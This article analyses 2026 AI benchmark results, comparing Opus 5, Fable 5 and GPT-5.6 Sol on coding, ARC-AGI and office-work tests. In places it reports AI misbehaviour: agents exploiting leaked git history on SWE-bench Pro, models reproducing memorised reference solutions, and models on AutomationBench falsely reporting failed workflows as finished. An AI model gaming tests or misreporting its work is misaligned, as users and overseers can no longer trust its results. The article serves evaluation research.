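But FrontierCode is meant to test whether a model can work out such limits for itself. Lu and colleagues expect the agent to infer what the maintainer wants from the same context a human contributor would have. If a contributor reorganized a file while fixing a small bug, the maintainer would probably ask them to remove the extra changes, because someone has to review those changes and they can introduce new bugs. The decline therefore shows a weakness in the model's judgment, although it is easy to work around. It is also a problem for users, who may turn the effort up for the work they most want done well.

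The size of the problem remains somewhat uncertain because Anthropic doesn't give a score with the instruction added. Opus 5 at max might beat its medium score of 53.4% or only return to it, and Fable 5 and Sol might also improve with the same instruction. The official score is the right one for comparing the models, but someone who runs Opus 5 at max without the instruction should expect less than 53.4%.

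A model should sometimes do more than the request asks, though that usually doesn't include tidying unrelated code. In an example from the launch post, Opus 5 fixed a bug in a package manager and also handled an edge case that the community's patch had missed. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes added criteria that give more weight to this kind of thoroughness, such as fixing the same bug in a related part of the code that the request did not mention.

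### What FrontierCode 2.0 reveals about the tie

Cognition released version 2.0 on 27 October. Its tasks come from 55% more projects than before and now include security patches and performance work. The reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines on average than those in version 1.1. Cognition's results at release did not include Opus 5 or Fable 5, but they showed that version 1.1 had compressed the differences between models' scores.

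| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

Opus 5.5 led Kimi K3 by 10.4 points on FrontierCode 1.1 and by 27.8 on version 2.0. It led Opus 5 by only 1.2 points on FrontierCode 1.1 but by 11.2 on CursorBench 4.0. Opus 5 and Fable 5 could therefore tie on FrontierCode 1.1 and still differ on larger jobs, with either model ahead.

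Cognition uses both benchmarks and its engineers' judgment to choose models for Devin. In Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, Silas Alberti, one of FrontierCode's creators, says "we trust no eval". The company has its engineers use each new model for a real day of work and asks whether they would keep the code.

### The SWE-bench tests

SWE-bench uses a simpler method. Each problem is a real issue from an open-source project, and a patch counts as correct if it passes the tests. Anthropic ran four versions of the benchmark on Opus 5, with five trials each.

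SWE-bench Verified, the best known of these tests, can no longer separate leading models. Opus 5 scored 96.0%, the equivalent of leaving 20 of 500 problems unsolved. The score is also hard to trust. OpenAI released the test in August 2024 and retired it in February 2026, according to Ganhotra (2026) in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*. According to the report on Composer 2, OpenAI had found evidence that leading models were reproducing the reference solutions from memory. Ganhotra also notes that some of the answers such benchmarks treat as correct contain errors. A higher score could therefore reflect better programming, better recall or a closer match to a faulty test.

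Opus 5 scored 79.2% on SWE-bench Pro and Fable 5 scored 80%, a difference too small to rank them. The test uses larger changes from actively maintained projects and was meant to be harder and less exposed to leaks, but it has had leaks too. SWE-bench projects use git, which records every change to the code. Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains that the original set-up returned the files to an earlier state but left the full history available to the agent. That history could include the fix the agent was supposed to write.

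The center collected examples of agents exploiting the set-up, then released a patched version that hides the history and restricts network access. Anthropic mentions neither protection in its short description of its SWE-bench Pro run. If both Claude models had the same access, a leak would probably have raised both scores, though not necessarily by the same amount.

Opus 5 leads on the other two versions. On SWE-bench Multilingual, it scored 89.5% to Fable 5's 86.6%. The gap is about nine of the 300 problems, which suggests a small advantage but doesn't establish one. Both models are also getting close to the maximum score, and these problems come from public code too.

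Opus 5 has a more convincing lead over Fable 5 on SWE-bench Multimodal, at 59.4% to 54.1%. Opus 4.8 scored 38.4%. The problems include screenshots or design mockups as well as text, and the scores leave plenty of room for improvement. Anthropic used its own harness, so the scores are better for comparing Claude models with each other than with rivals. The result fits with Opus 5's lead on OSWorld 2.0, where the model also has to interpret what is on a screen. Of the four SWE-bench versions, this one gives the best evidence that Opus 5 is better than Fable 5 at coding problems that include images.

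### DeepSWE, ProgramBench and smaller tests

DeepSWE v1.1 has 113 long programming tasks, which its creators wrote from scratch so that models could not have seen the solutions in training. Opus 5 averaged 68.8% and Fable 5 averaged 69.7%, a gap of about one task. Sol scored 72.7%, or about four tasks more than Opus 5. This is the only coding test in Anthropic's summary table where Sol leads both Claude models. Each company ran its own model, which may account for some of that lead.

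Opus 5 leads Sol by 14.6 points on SWE-bench Pro, 5.9 on FrontierCode and 2.8 on CursorBench, but trails by 3.9 on DeepSWE. Cognition and Cursor keep their tasks private, and DeepSWE's are original, so SWE-bench Pro is the test most exposed to leaked solutions. Leaks may have inflated Opus 5's lead there, though different harnesses or a real difference in skill could also explain it. Either way, the 14.6-point lead is a poor guide to how the two models compare on unfamiliar code.

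In ProgramBench, a model must write code that behaves the same way as an existing program, without seeing that program's source code. The model gets the documentation and the compiled program, which is the version a computer runs, but it has no internet access or tools that turn the compiled program back into source code. The 200 tasks range from small command-line utilities to large systems such as the database SQLite and the video tool FFmpeg.

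Anthropic dropped 34 tasks on which even the original program failed more than a tenth of the hidden tests. On the remaining 166, each model worked through five episodes, starting each new one from the code it had already written.

| Model | Hidden tests passed after episode 1 | After episode 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 83% | 93% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 84% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80% | 90% |

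Opus 5 starts a point behind Mythos 5 and finishes level. Opus 4.8 finishes only three points lower, so the final score doesn't separate these models well. The score is the share of tests passed rather than the share of programs fully rebuilt, so a program that passes 93% of its tests could still lack a feature that someone needs. The comparison uses Mythos 5, and Fable 5 could score lower if its stricter classifiers flagged some of the work on compiled programs.

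Terminal-Bench 2.1, the predecessor of Frontier-Bench, is also no longer much use for ranking these models because scores on it are bunched together. Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* now uses Terminal-Bench 4.1 alongside FrontierCode 2.0.

Opus 5 and Fable 5 also performed almost equally well on a small test from outside the AI companies. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) published results on the Ruby on Rails website for 17 models on 21 tasks using Rails, a framework for building web applications. Opus 5 succeeded in 58 of 63 runs and Fable 5 in 57. Fable 5.1, released shortly before the results appeared, also succeeded in 58. Kimi K3 matched Fable 5 at 90% despite scoring almost ten points lower on CursorBench 3.2, so the Rails test is probably too easy to tell strong models apart.

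## ARC-AGI: a record on the third version only

Opus 5 set a record on only one of the three ARC-AGI tests. It scored 30.16% on ARC-AGI-3, almost four times GPT-5.6 Sol's result, but the record stood for less than six weeks. Opus 5 trailed Sol on ARC-AGI-2 and tied with it on ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize designs all three tests to use puzzles that are new to the test-taker, so that a good score reflects learning rather than stored knowledge. The ARC-AGI-3 result is strong evidence that Opus 5 handles unfamiliar puzzle games better than Sol or Opus 4.8 under the same test conditions, but weaker evidence of a general ability to learn.

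### From static grids to games

ARC-AGI-1 dates from 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of colored grids, at most 30 cells on a side. The same rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the model has to work out that rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, keeps this format but needs longer chains of reasoning. According to ARC Prize's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people take an average of about 30 seconds to solve a task in the first version and 300 seconds in the second.

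ARC-AGI-3 replaces the static puzzles with small games on a 64-by-64 grid. Nobody tells the model the rules or the goal. On each turn it sees the grid and chooses one action, such as pressing a key or clicking a cell. Nothing changes until it acts, so quick reactions don't help. The games avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols, and rely on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. The first level of each game is easy and shows the player how the game responds. Later levels combine what earlier levels introduced.

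Of the 135 games, 25 are public. *Schema* (2026), a paper that tests an agent on the public games, reports that they have 183 levels in total. ARC Prize uses another 55 games, the semi-private set, for the official scores of commercial models, and keeps the last 55 for its competition.

ARC Prize says that humans can solve all the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. This does not mean that a typical person finishes every game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's play logs that the average human tester would score 48%.

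### How ARC-AGI-3 scores a game

The score compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people needed on their first try. For each level, ARC Prize ranks the people who finished it by how many actions they used and takes the middle one as the human baseline. If the baseline is *h* actions and the model takes *a* actions, then

level score = (*h* / *a*)²

If the baseline is 20 actions and the model takes 40, its efficiency is 20/40, or one half, and squaring that gives a score of 25% for the level. With 30 actions, it would score 44%. ARC Prize gives a small, capped bonus to a model that beats the baseline.

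Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the fifth a weight of 5, for a total of 15. If a model matches the baseline on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and never finishes the fifth, its score for the game is

(1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 1 + 4 × 0.25 + 5 × 0) / 15 = 7/15, or about 47%

The model finished four out of five levels but still received less than half the credit. The benchmark score is the average over all the games.

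Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can think for any length of time between them. But it can't keep guessing, because ARC Prize stops it once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. Since the levels come in order, a model that never works out the second level also scores nothing on the third, fourth and fifth. A modest improvement in working out rules can therefore raise the score a lot.

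For the same reasons, Opus 5's score of 30.16% doesn't mean that it solved 30% of the games. A model would score about 30% if it finished every level with about 1.8 times as many actions as people, or if it used as many actions as people in three games out of ten and completed no levels in the rest.

Opus 5's results on the public games look more like the second pattern. It completed five that no model had beaten before, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that it played four of the five at or above human level. Still, models had solved only six of the 25 public games by then. ARC Prize later saw a similar pattern in a stronger model, which generally needed about as many actions as a person once it understood a game.

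### The verified scores

The table gives ARC Prize's results in percent, with the Fable 5 scores that were missing from Anthropic's summary table.

| Test | Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 97.5 | 97.5 | 98.5 | 92.5 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 90.4 | 92.5 | 89.2 | 72.1 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 30.16 | 7.78 | – | 1.52 |

Opus 5 scored 30.16 on ARC-AGI-3 and the next-best model scored 7.78. Opus 5's score is 3.9 times as high, though Anthropic claimed only three times. The difference of 22.4 points is a better guide to the size of the lead, because ratios look dramatic when the lower score is close to zero. Opus 5 also scored about 20 times as high as Opus 4.8.

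ARC Prize runs each test only once, but a lead this large is unlikely to be luck. With 55 games and an average of 30.16%, the standard error of Opus 5's score is at most about 6 points, and Sol's is at most about 4. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is at most about 7 points, a third of the lead.

The two models also ran at different effort settings. Sol ran at max, while Opus 5 ran at high because ARC Prize had too little time before the launch to test it at max. More effort might have raised Opus 5's score. On ARC-AGI-2, Opus 5 gained 2.1 points between high and max, and OpenAI's later GPT-6 Astra gained 7.9 points on ARC-AGI-3. But on FrontierCode, Opus 5 did worse at its highest settings.

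Opus 5's record run also cost less than Sol's, at $20,700 compared with $25,100, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Opus 5's run cost about $376 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game they completed.

On ARC-AGI-2, Opus 5 trails Sol by 2.1 points, a gap small enough to be partly chance. ARC Prize's results for the test's 120 public tasks suggest how much a model's answers vary. Opus 5 solved eight tasks at max that it missed at high, but also three at high that it missed at max. On a set of that size, 2.1 points is two or three tasks.

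ARC-AGI-1 can no longer rank the leading models, because ten models share the top score of 98.5% in ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists verified scores up to 20 November.

Fable 5 had no ARC-AGI scores at launch because Anthropic retains the model's data for 30 days. To test a commercial model, ARC Prize has to send its private puzzles to the developer's servers, and it requires developers to keep none of that data. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, ARC Prize declined to run the tests rather than let Anthropic retain its puzzles. Anthropic does not require this retention for general access to Opus 5.

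ARC Prize has since published Fable 5's scores on the two older tests, which are within about a point of Opus 5's. It still lists no ARC-AGI-3 score for Fable 5. The Decoder reports that ARC Prize put Anthropic's "Fable-class" models at around 20%, but doesn't give the test conditions. If that figure comes from the same games as Opus 5's score, Opus 5's lead over Fable 5 would be about ten points, much smaller and less certain than its lead over Sol.

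### Turning a puzzle into algebra

ARC Prize attributes the record to better reasoning, which lets Opus 5 explore and plan more independently in games it hasn't seen. In its main example, a game called Axis Reflect, Opus 5 described the layout in algebraic notation, wrote equations for the reflections and cleared eight levels in 294 actions. ARC Prize had not seen a model write reflection equations before.

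For example, a vertical mirror at column *c* reflects an object at column *x* to column 2*c* − *x*. With the mirror at column 30, a block at column 22 appears at column 38. A player who knows this equation can calculate where to put the block or the mirror without using actions to try positions one by one.

The equation helps only a player who has recognized that the game is about reflection, and Opus 5 had to infer that from how the grid changed. It had no code interpreter or other tools. It could carry the text of its replies from one turn to the next, so a compact formula was also a good way to preserve what it had learned.

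Still, reflection is a standard part of school mathematics and was certainly in Opus 5's training data. The game tested whether the model could recognize that the idea applied in an unfamiliar setting, which is a valuable skill but a narrower one than inventing a new idea.

### General learning or practice with this kind of game

The main evidence for general learning comes from the private games. ARC Prize designed them to share few mechanics with the public games, so a model could not do well by memorizing the public set. It also rejected levels that random play solved more than once in 10,000 attempts. Opus 5 must have worked out a fair number of rules it had not seen in that form.

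But a model can practice a type of game without seeing the games in the test. ARC Prize released a preview of ARC-AGI-3 with playable games in July 2025, a year before Opus 5 came out, and launched the full test in March 2026. A developer could have created many similar games, let a model play them and rewarded it for exploring efficiently and finding the goal. The Decoder considers such training a plausible reason for the jump. Anthropic has not explained the jump, and the timing alone doesn't show that Anthropic trained the model this way.

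ARC Prize believes something similar happened with the first two versions, deliberately or by accident. Its *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes a run in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to a color as "Green (3)". ARC's puzzle files use 3 for green, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the color codes. The model had evidently seen a lot of ARC material in training.

Guanghan Ning tested this explanation with Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games. Opus 5 scored 43.4, statistically tied with Fable 5 and Kimi K3, and improved on Opus 4.8 by far less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle built from common mechanics before making its first move, but scored below Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning argued that this pattern fits training on data specific to the genre, although the results can't establish what data Anthropic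 used.

Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, replied that the results don't rule out a broader improvement. He said the conventional puzzle may be a weak test of novelty because its mechanics are familiar, and a poor result on one unusual game could be an isolated setback. He also noted that Opus 4.8 had beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite its much lower overall score. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 did show broader gains on Witness, but they were far smaller.

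Kamradt's point about the individual games makes one bad result on Witness less surprising, but it also means the improvement on ARC-AGI-3 was uneven. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5 Is Highly Capable, But Is No Mythos*, suggests that Opus 5 looks for familiar patterns, which usually works but sometimes misleads it. Experienced human players can make the same mistake in a game that breaks the conventions of its genre.

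The difference in the size of the gains is weaker evidence than it appears. On ARC-AGI-3, a model scores almost nothing on a game until it understands the early levels, and then it can quickly collect most of the points. Opus 4.8 may have been just short of that threshold on many games. If Witness gives more credit for partial progress, the same improvement in reasoning would produce a smaller rise there.

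The tie with Fable 5 and Kimi K3 on Witness is stronger evidence against a large general advance in learning unfamiliar games, which should have put Opus 5 ahead of both. The other tests don't show such an advance either. Opus 5 is about level with Fable 5 on ordinary coding, and it trails Sol on ARC-AGI-2, which also requires finding hidden rules, though scores there leave little room for a large lead.

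Opus 5 probably did get better at exploring and solving puzzle games, and improved less on other tasks. Training on similar games could have caused this, but so could better general reasoning, helped by a scoring system that magnifies progress at the bottom of the scale. Telling these explanations apart would require detailed results from many more games that differ from ARC's, as Kamradt acknowledged.

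### How much of the lead came from the harness

Five days after Opus 5 appeared, OpenAI raised another objection to the comparison, arguing that ARC Prize's harness had made Sol lose what it had learned. The harness discarded Sol's reasoning after each action and began deleting the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Sol therefore had to work out the game again each turn from the moves and brief notes that remained.

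OpenAI reran the 25 public games with two settings that it uses in its own products. The first kept Sol's reasoning from turn to turn, and the second summarized old messages instead of deleting them. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many output tokens.

The 38.3% is higher than Opus 5's 30.16%, but the two figures come from different games. With the official harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.78% on the semi-private ones, so the public set seems to be easier for it. ARC Prize describes the public games as easier in its paper but as harder in its current testing policy.

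If the new settings raised Sol's semi-private score by the same factor of 2.9, it would reach about 22%, still behind Opus 5. This is a rough guess, because the gain could differ between the two sets and Opus 5 might also score higher with more of its reasoning preserved. Still, OpenAI's result suggests that much of Opus 5's fourfold lead could disappear under conditions that suit Sol.

François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, largely accepted OpenAI's argument. In a reply reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses built for the test but allowed general settings that every customer can use. He saw "a potential parity issue" when developers use different settings, but considered this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and cost. The Decoder also says ARC Prize may have tested Sol through an older type of interface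 that lacked features Claude's interface already had, which would have made the original comparison unfair to OpenAI.

Opus 5 has scored far higher with more help. *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 99.95% using Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit from Amazon Web Services for building AI agents. The harness saves each board to a text file and lets Opus 5 search the history and write Python scripts. The toolkit's developers also say that Nvidia's harness reached 100% with the same model.

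These figures don't replace the official score, because outside teams normally have access only to the public games, and ARC Prize has shown that a program can score 100% on those by replaying human moves. A harness can also help on some games and not others. In ARC Prize's early tests, one harness raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0% on another. Strands Agents' result still makes it plausible that memory and the lack of tools, as well as any limits in its reasoning, held Opus 5 back in the official test.

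### How quickly the record fell

Two models passed Opus 5 on ARC Prize's list on 2 September, 40 days after Opus 5's release. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 35.0%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored much higher. By then ARC Prize was also testing models with a second harness, the Provider Adapter, which lets each model use its developer's memory features. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves.

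In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. With its reasoning effort set to none, it still scored 96.7% with the adapter, 34 points above its best standard score. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's 7.8%, which news reports widely compared with Astra's 99.9%, came from the standard harness. Astra's 62.7% is therefore the fair comparison with the July scores, and it is still more than twice Opus 5's result.

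The leading models improved again in November. The first column of scores below shows results with the standard harness, and the second shows the higher figure in ARC Prize's list.

| Model | Date in ARC Prize's list | Standard harness | Higher listed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 30.16% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 September | 62.7% | 99.95% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 79% | 97.72% |
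| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | 70.3% | 100% |

The two standard scores for November come from Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* and *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, which quotes ARC Prize. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models. ARC Prize's list doesn't include the harness used for each score, but Fable 5.2's 97.72% is too far above its standard score to have come from the same conditions.

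The ranking of the two newest models depends on the harness. Fable 5.2 leads by about nine points with the standard harness, while GPT-6.2 Astra leads by about two on the higher scores obtained without it, where both models are near the maximum. The standard harness now separates them better, although its results are less informative about how each model performs in its maker's own products.

With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, which ARC Prize called meaningful progress toward generalization. But ARC Prize did not treat even Astra's near-perfect score as proof of general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much work outside them lacks.

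## GDPval-AA and other tests of office work

Opus 5 scored higher than Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on all four tests of office work in Anthropic's summary table. Its lead over Fable 5 is more consistent on these tests than in coding, and three of the four results come from outside organizations. It is harder to tell how much better Opus 5 is in practice, because each test has its own scoring rule.

### OpenAI's GDPval tasks

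GDPval (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is a set of tasks that OpenAI built from work people do for pay. OpenAI began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. Within those sectors, it chose the 44 occupations that involve mainly computer work and have the largest total wages. People in these occupations earn a combined total of about $3 trillion a year.

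Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and the finished product the professional made. The full set has 1,320 tasks, of which OpenAI published 220, five for each occupation. The median published task takes a professional five hours.

In one task, the model acts as a touring band's audio technician and has to produce a one-page stage plan as a PDF. The plan needs icons for the amplifiers, microphones and monitor speakers, and numbered lists of inputs and outputs. Some details are easy to miss. The drummer sings and wants a monitor at about the ten o'clock position, and the bass player also plays an accordion, which needs its own connection box.

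In OpenAI's original test, professionals compared unlabeled work from a model and a human expert. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human expert in 47.6% of comparisons.

### From pairs of documents to Elo ratings

Artificial Analysis uses the same 220 tasks in GDPval-AA, but AI models judge the work by comparing one model's output with another's. The human expert's version does not affect the score.

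Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the current procedure. Each model works in Stirrup, the firm's open-source harness, where it can run code, search the web and look at images. The model has up to 250 turns, cannot ask questions, and finishes by submitting its files. A judge then receives the request, the reference files and two models' submissions, labeled only A and B in random order. The judge reads documents as text and as images, and decides which submission responds better to the task.

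One of three models judges each comparison. The current judges are GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Opus 5 itself. The July panel must have been at least partly different, because Gemini 3.8 Flash came out after the launch results.

Artificial Analysis fits one Elo rating per model to these judgments. With *d* as the first model's lead in points, the standard formula is

expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

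Opus 5 leads Fable 5 by 114 points. This gives Opus 5 an expected win rate of 1/(1 + 10^(−114/400)), or about 66%, counting a tie as half a win.

| Model | GDPval-AA v2 rating | Expected win rate for Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1861 | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1747 | 66% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1736 | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1593 | 82% |

A judge should therefore prefer Opus 5's work to Fable 5's on about two tasks in three. That is a clear advantage, but a customer who switched from Fable 5 to Opus 5 would still get a worse document fairly often. The ratings also don't show whether either document was good enough to use, because only the gaps between ratings matter. Adding 500 points to every rating would leave the win rates unchanged.

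The lead is unlikely to be due to chance. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* lists a 95% interval of ±18 points for Opus 5's current rating. If both models had intervals of that size in July, the margin of error for the gap between them was about ±25 points.

The effort setting matters more than the choice between Opus 5 and Fable 5. Opus 5's best setting is rated 407 points above its worst, which the formula implies would give it a 91% win rate between the two. The worst setting is rated about 1454, well below Opus 4.8 at 1593. Anthropic reports a rating of 1827 at xhigh with 25% fewer output tokens, still 80 points above Fable 5.

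On version 2 of GDPval-AA, Opus 5 has a rating of 1861 and Fable 5 has 1747. Fable 5's rating of 1932 is from the first version and isn't comparable, because Artificial Analysis reset the scale when it launched version 2 on 15 June, six days after Fable 5's release. The first version also had a single judge, Gemini 3 Pro, and allowed only 100 turns, according to *GDPval-AA v2*, a wiki article on systems-analysis.ru.

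### AA-Briefcase: better analysis, plainer slides

Artificial Analysis built AA-Briefcase and keeps it private. The model must find what it needs in a much larger collection of files than in GDPval, where it gets a complete request and a few files. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* describes four projects with 91 tasks and thousands of input files, in fields such as data science, product management and corporate strategy. The files include emails, chat exports, interview transcripts, spreadsheets and board papers, and some requirements appear only in these files.

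Each project simulates several weeks of work, with up to five tasks a week. The model does each task in a separate run, without its own earlier work. For some later tasks, it receives standard versions of the earlier documents instead. Unlike in a real project, a mistake in week one therefore cannot affect the work in week four. AA-Briefcase is a better test of whether a model can find and use scattered information than of whether it can keep a long project consistent.

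A judge checks each submission against a list of pass-or-fail criteria. In separate comparisons, judges decide which of two submissions has the better analysis and which looks more professional. Artificial Analysis turns the criteria scores into simulated head-to-head matches and combines them with the analysis and presentation results into one rating.

| Model | Overall rating |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, max | 1720 |
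| Claude Opus 5, xhigh | 1693 |
| Claude Opus 5, high | 1606 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1574 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 1505 |
| Claude Opus 5, medium | 1470 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1346 |
| Claude Opus 5, low | 1223 |

Opus 5 leads Fable 5 by 146 points and Sol by 215, wider margins than on GDPval-AA. Under the formula, a 146-point lead corresponds to a 70% win rate, but part of that would come from the artificial matches, so it doesn't mean a judge would prefer Opus 5's document to Fable 5's seven times in ten.

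Artificial Analysis rates analytical quality and presentation separately. Opus 5 has a rating of 2016 for analytical quality, nearly 300 points above Fable 5, which implies that judges would prefer Opus 5's analysis more than 80% of the time. For presentation, Opus 5 has 1628 and Sol has 1666, which implies that judges would prefer Sol's presentation in about 55% of comparisons.

The strengths were reversed in 2025, when the human experts who graded the original GDPval found that Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on formatting and layout, and GPT-5 on accuracy. The newer pattern is better for Anthropic's customers in most office work, because tidying a slide takes less time than redoing the analysis behind it.

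At max effort, Opus 5 averaged 36 minutes and 103 turns per task, compared with 24 minutes and 55 turns for Opus 4.8. At high effort, it took about 26 minutes and still ranked ahead of Fable 5.

### AutomationBench: complete workflows or nothing

AutomationBench tests whether a model can carry out a routine business process across several programs. It comes from Zapier, which sells software for connecting business applications. *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) describes simulated versions of 47 applications, including email, calendars, spreadsheets and customer databases. The model gets one instruction and has to find the right commands among about 500 without asking anyone for help.

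In a sample task, a Zoom meeting and a calendar event overlap. The model has to look up the company's priority rules in a spreadsheet, decide which of the two takes precedence, and add "[RESCHEDULED]" to the title of the other. It then posts a summary with both ID numbers in the right Slack channel. It may also have to check the inbox for an email that overrides the rules.

A program, rather than an AI judge, inspects the final state of every application, and the model earns credit only if everything is correct. Some checks look for actions the model shouldn't have taken, such as emailing the whole company to be sure of reaching one person.

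Opus 5 completed 26.0% of the private tasks used for the leaderboard, about one and a half times Fable 5's 17.4%. Sol completed 18.1% and Opus 4.8 completed 17.0%. With at least 600 private tasks, the standard error of the 8.6-point difference between Opus 5 and Fable 5 is at most about 2.4 points, even if the two models' results are independent. Anthropic doesn't give the effort setting for Fable 5's score, so a lower setting could explain part of the gap. It probably doesn't explain all of it, since Opus 5 still scored 24% at medium effort.

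When Zapier introduced the test in April, the best score was 9.9%, from Claude Opus 4.7. Scores have risen quickly since then, but Opus 5 still failed almost three in four workflows. Shepard and Salimans deliberately made the tasks hard by finding out what current models struggled with, then adding irrelevant records, misleading names and conflicting rules. On a separate set of simple workflows without these traps, even the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 97%.

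In Zapier's April runs, Opus 4.7 reported success in 72% of the tasks it failed, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 91%. One common error was to process most of a list, such as ten of twelve emails, and then report that the job was finished. The runs predate Opus 5, which may make false reports less often, but anyone using it for this kind of work should still check the results in the applications.

### OSWorld 2.0: 70.6% is probably partial credit

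Unlike AutomationBench, which gives the model direct commands, OSWorld 2.0 gives it a desktop computer with a screen, mouse and keyboard. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a paper from the research group XLANG Lab, describes a task in which the model files an expense claim. The model must follow a PDF guide, match receipts to bank records, find an employee's details in an old report and react to an email that arrives halfway through.

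Opus 5 scored 70.6%, Fable 5 66.1% and Sol 62.6%. The benchmark has 108 tasks, with an average of 27 checkpoints each. Epoch AI explains that it produces two scores, the share of tasks where every checkpoint passes and the average share of checkpoints passed. Opus 5's 70.6% is almost certainly the second score, although Anthropic calls it a "first-attempt success rate", which would mean that Opus 5 completed about 76 tasks.

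Anthropic's table gives Opus 4.8 a score of 55.7%. In the benchmark's paper, Opus 4.8 fully completed 20.6% of the tasks and earned 54.8% in partial credit, so Anthropic's figure appears to be a partial-credit score. Steel.dev, which keeps a leaderboard of published results, also lists the scores for Fable 5 and Sol as partial credit.

Snorkel AI, which also helped build this benchmark, reports both measures in *Computer Use*. The leaderboard has two entries for Opus 5 at max effort with the same tools.

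| Model and entry | Tasks fully completed | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, higher entry | 44.3% | 77.7% |
| Claude Opus 5, lower entry | 31.4% | 68.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% |

Opus 5 leads Sol in both entries, but its lead in completed tasks could be 4 points or 17. The two entries have the same label, so they may differ because the task set or something else in the test changed. Opus 5 completed fewer than half of the tasks in both. Its 4.5-point lead over Fable 5 is in partial credit only, and the gap in completed tasks could be larger or smaller.

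The models don't always use the mouse and keyboard as a person would. In the paper's analysis, about 37% of Opus 4.7's actions used code, commands or direct file changes, and about the same share used the visible interface. For GPT-5.5, code, commands and direct file changes made up 78% of actions. This is often efficient, but it means a high score is only partly evidence of skill at reading screens and clicking buttons.

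### How much depends on the pass rule

Scores on Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark can depend heavily on the rule for passing a task. Each task resembles a short request from a law firm's partner to a junior lawyer, with a file of emails, templates and case documents. An AI judge checks the work against criteria written by experts, with a median of 56 per task. On the public tasks, Opus 5 met 93.7% of the criteria, but it met every criterion on only 23.6% of tasks.

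A median task with 93.7% of its criteria met has about three and a half misses. If Opus 5 had the same chance of meeting every criterion, and each result were independent, its chance of meeting all 56 would be

0.937^56 ≈ 0.027, or about 3%

The actual rate of 23.6% is much higher, which means that the misses are concentrated in some tasks while others have none. Under the same assumptions, a model would have to meet about 98.8% of criteria to pass half of the tasks completely. A five-point improvement in the share of criteria met would then raise the share of tasks passed completely from almost zero to 50%.

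A longer checklist also lowers the chance of a perfect result. The same calculation gives a 23% chance with 23 criteria, the shortest list in the public set, and about 6% with 44. In a later version of Harvey's private set, the lists have 44 to 90 criteria. If the version Harvey used in July was similar, the lack of short lists could help explain why Opus 5's pass rate was only about half as high on the private tasks as on the public ones.

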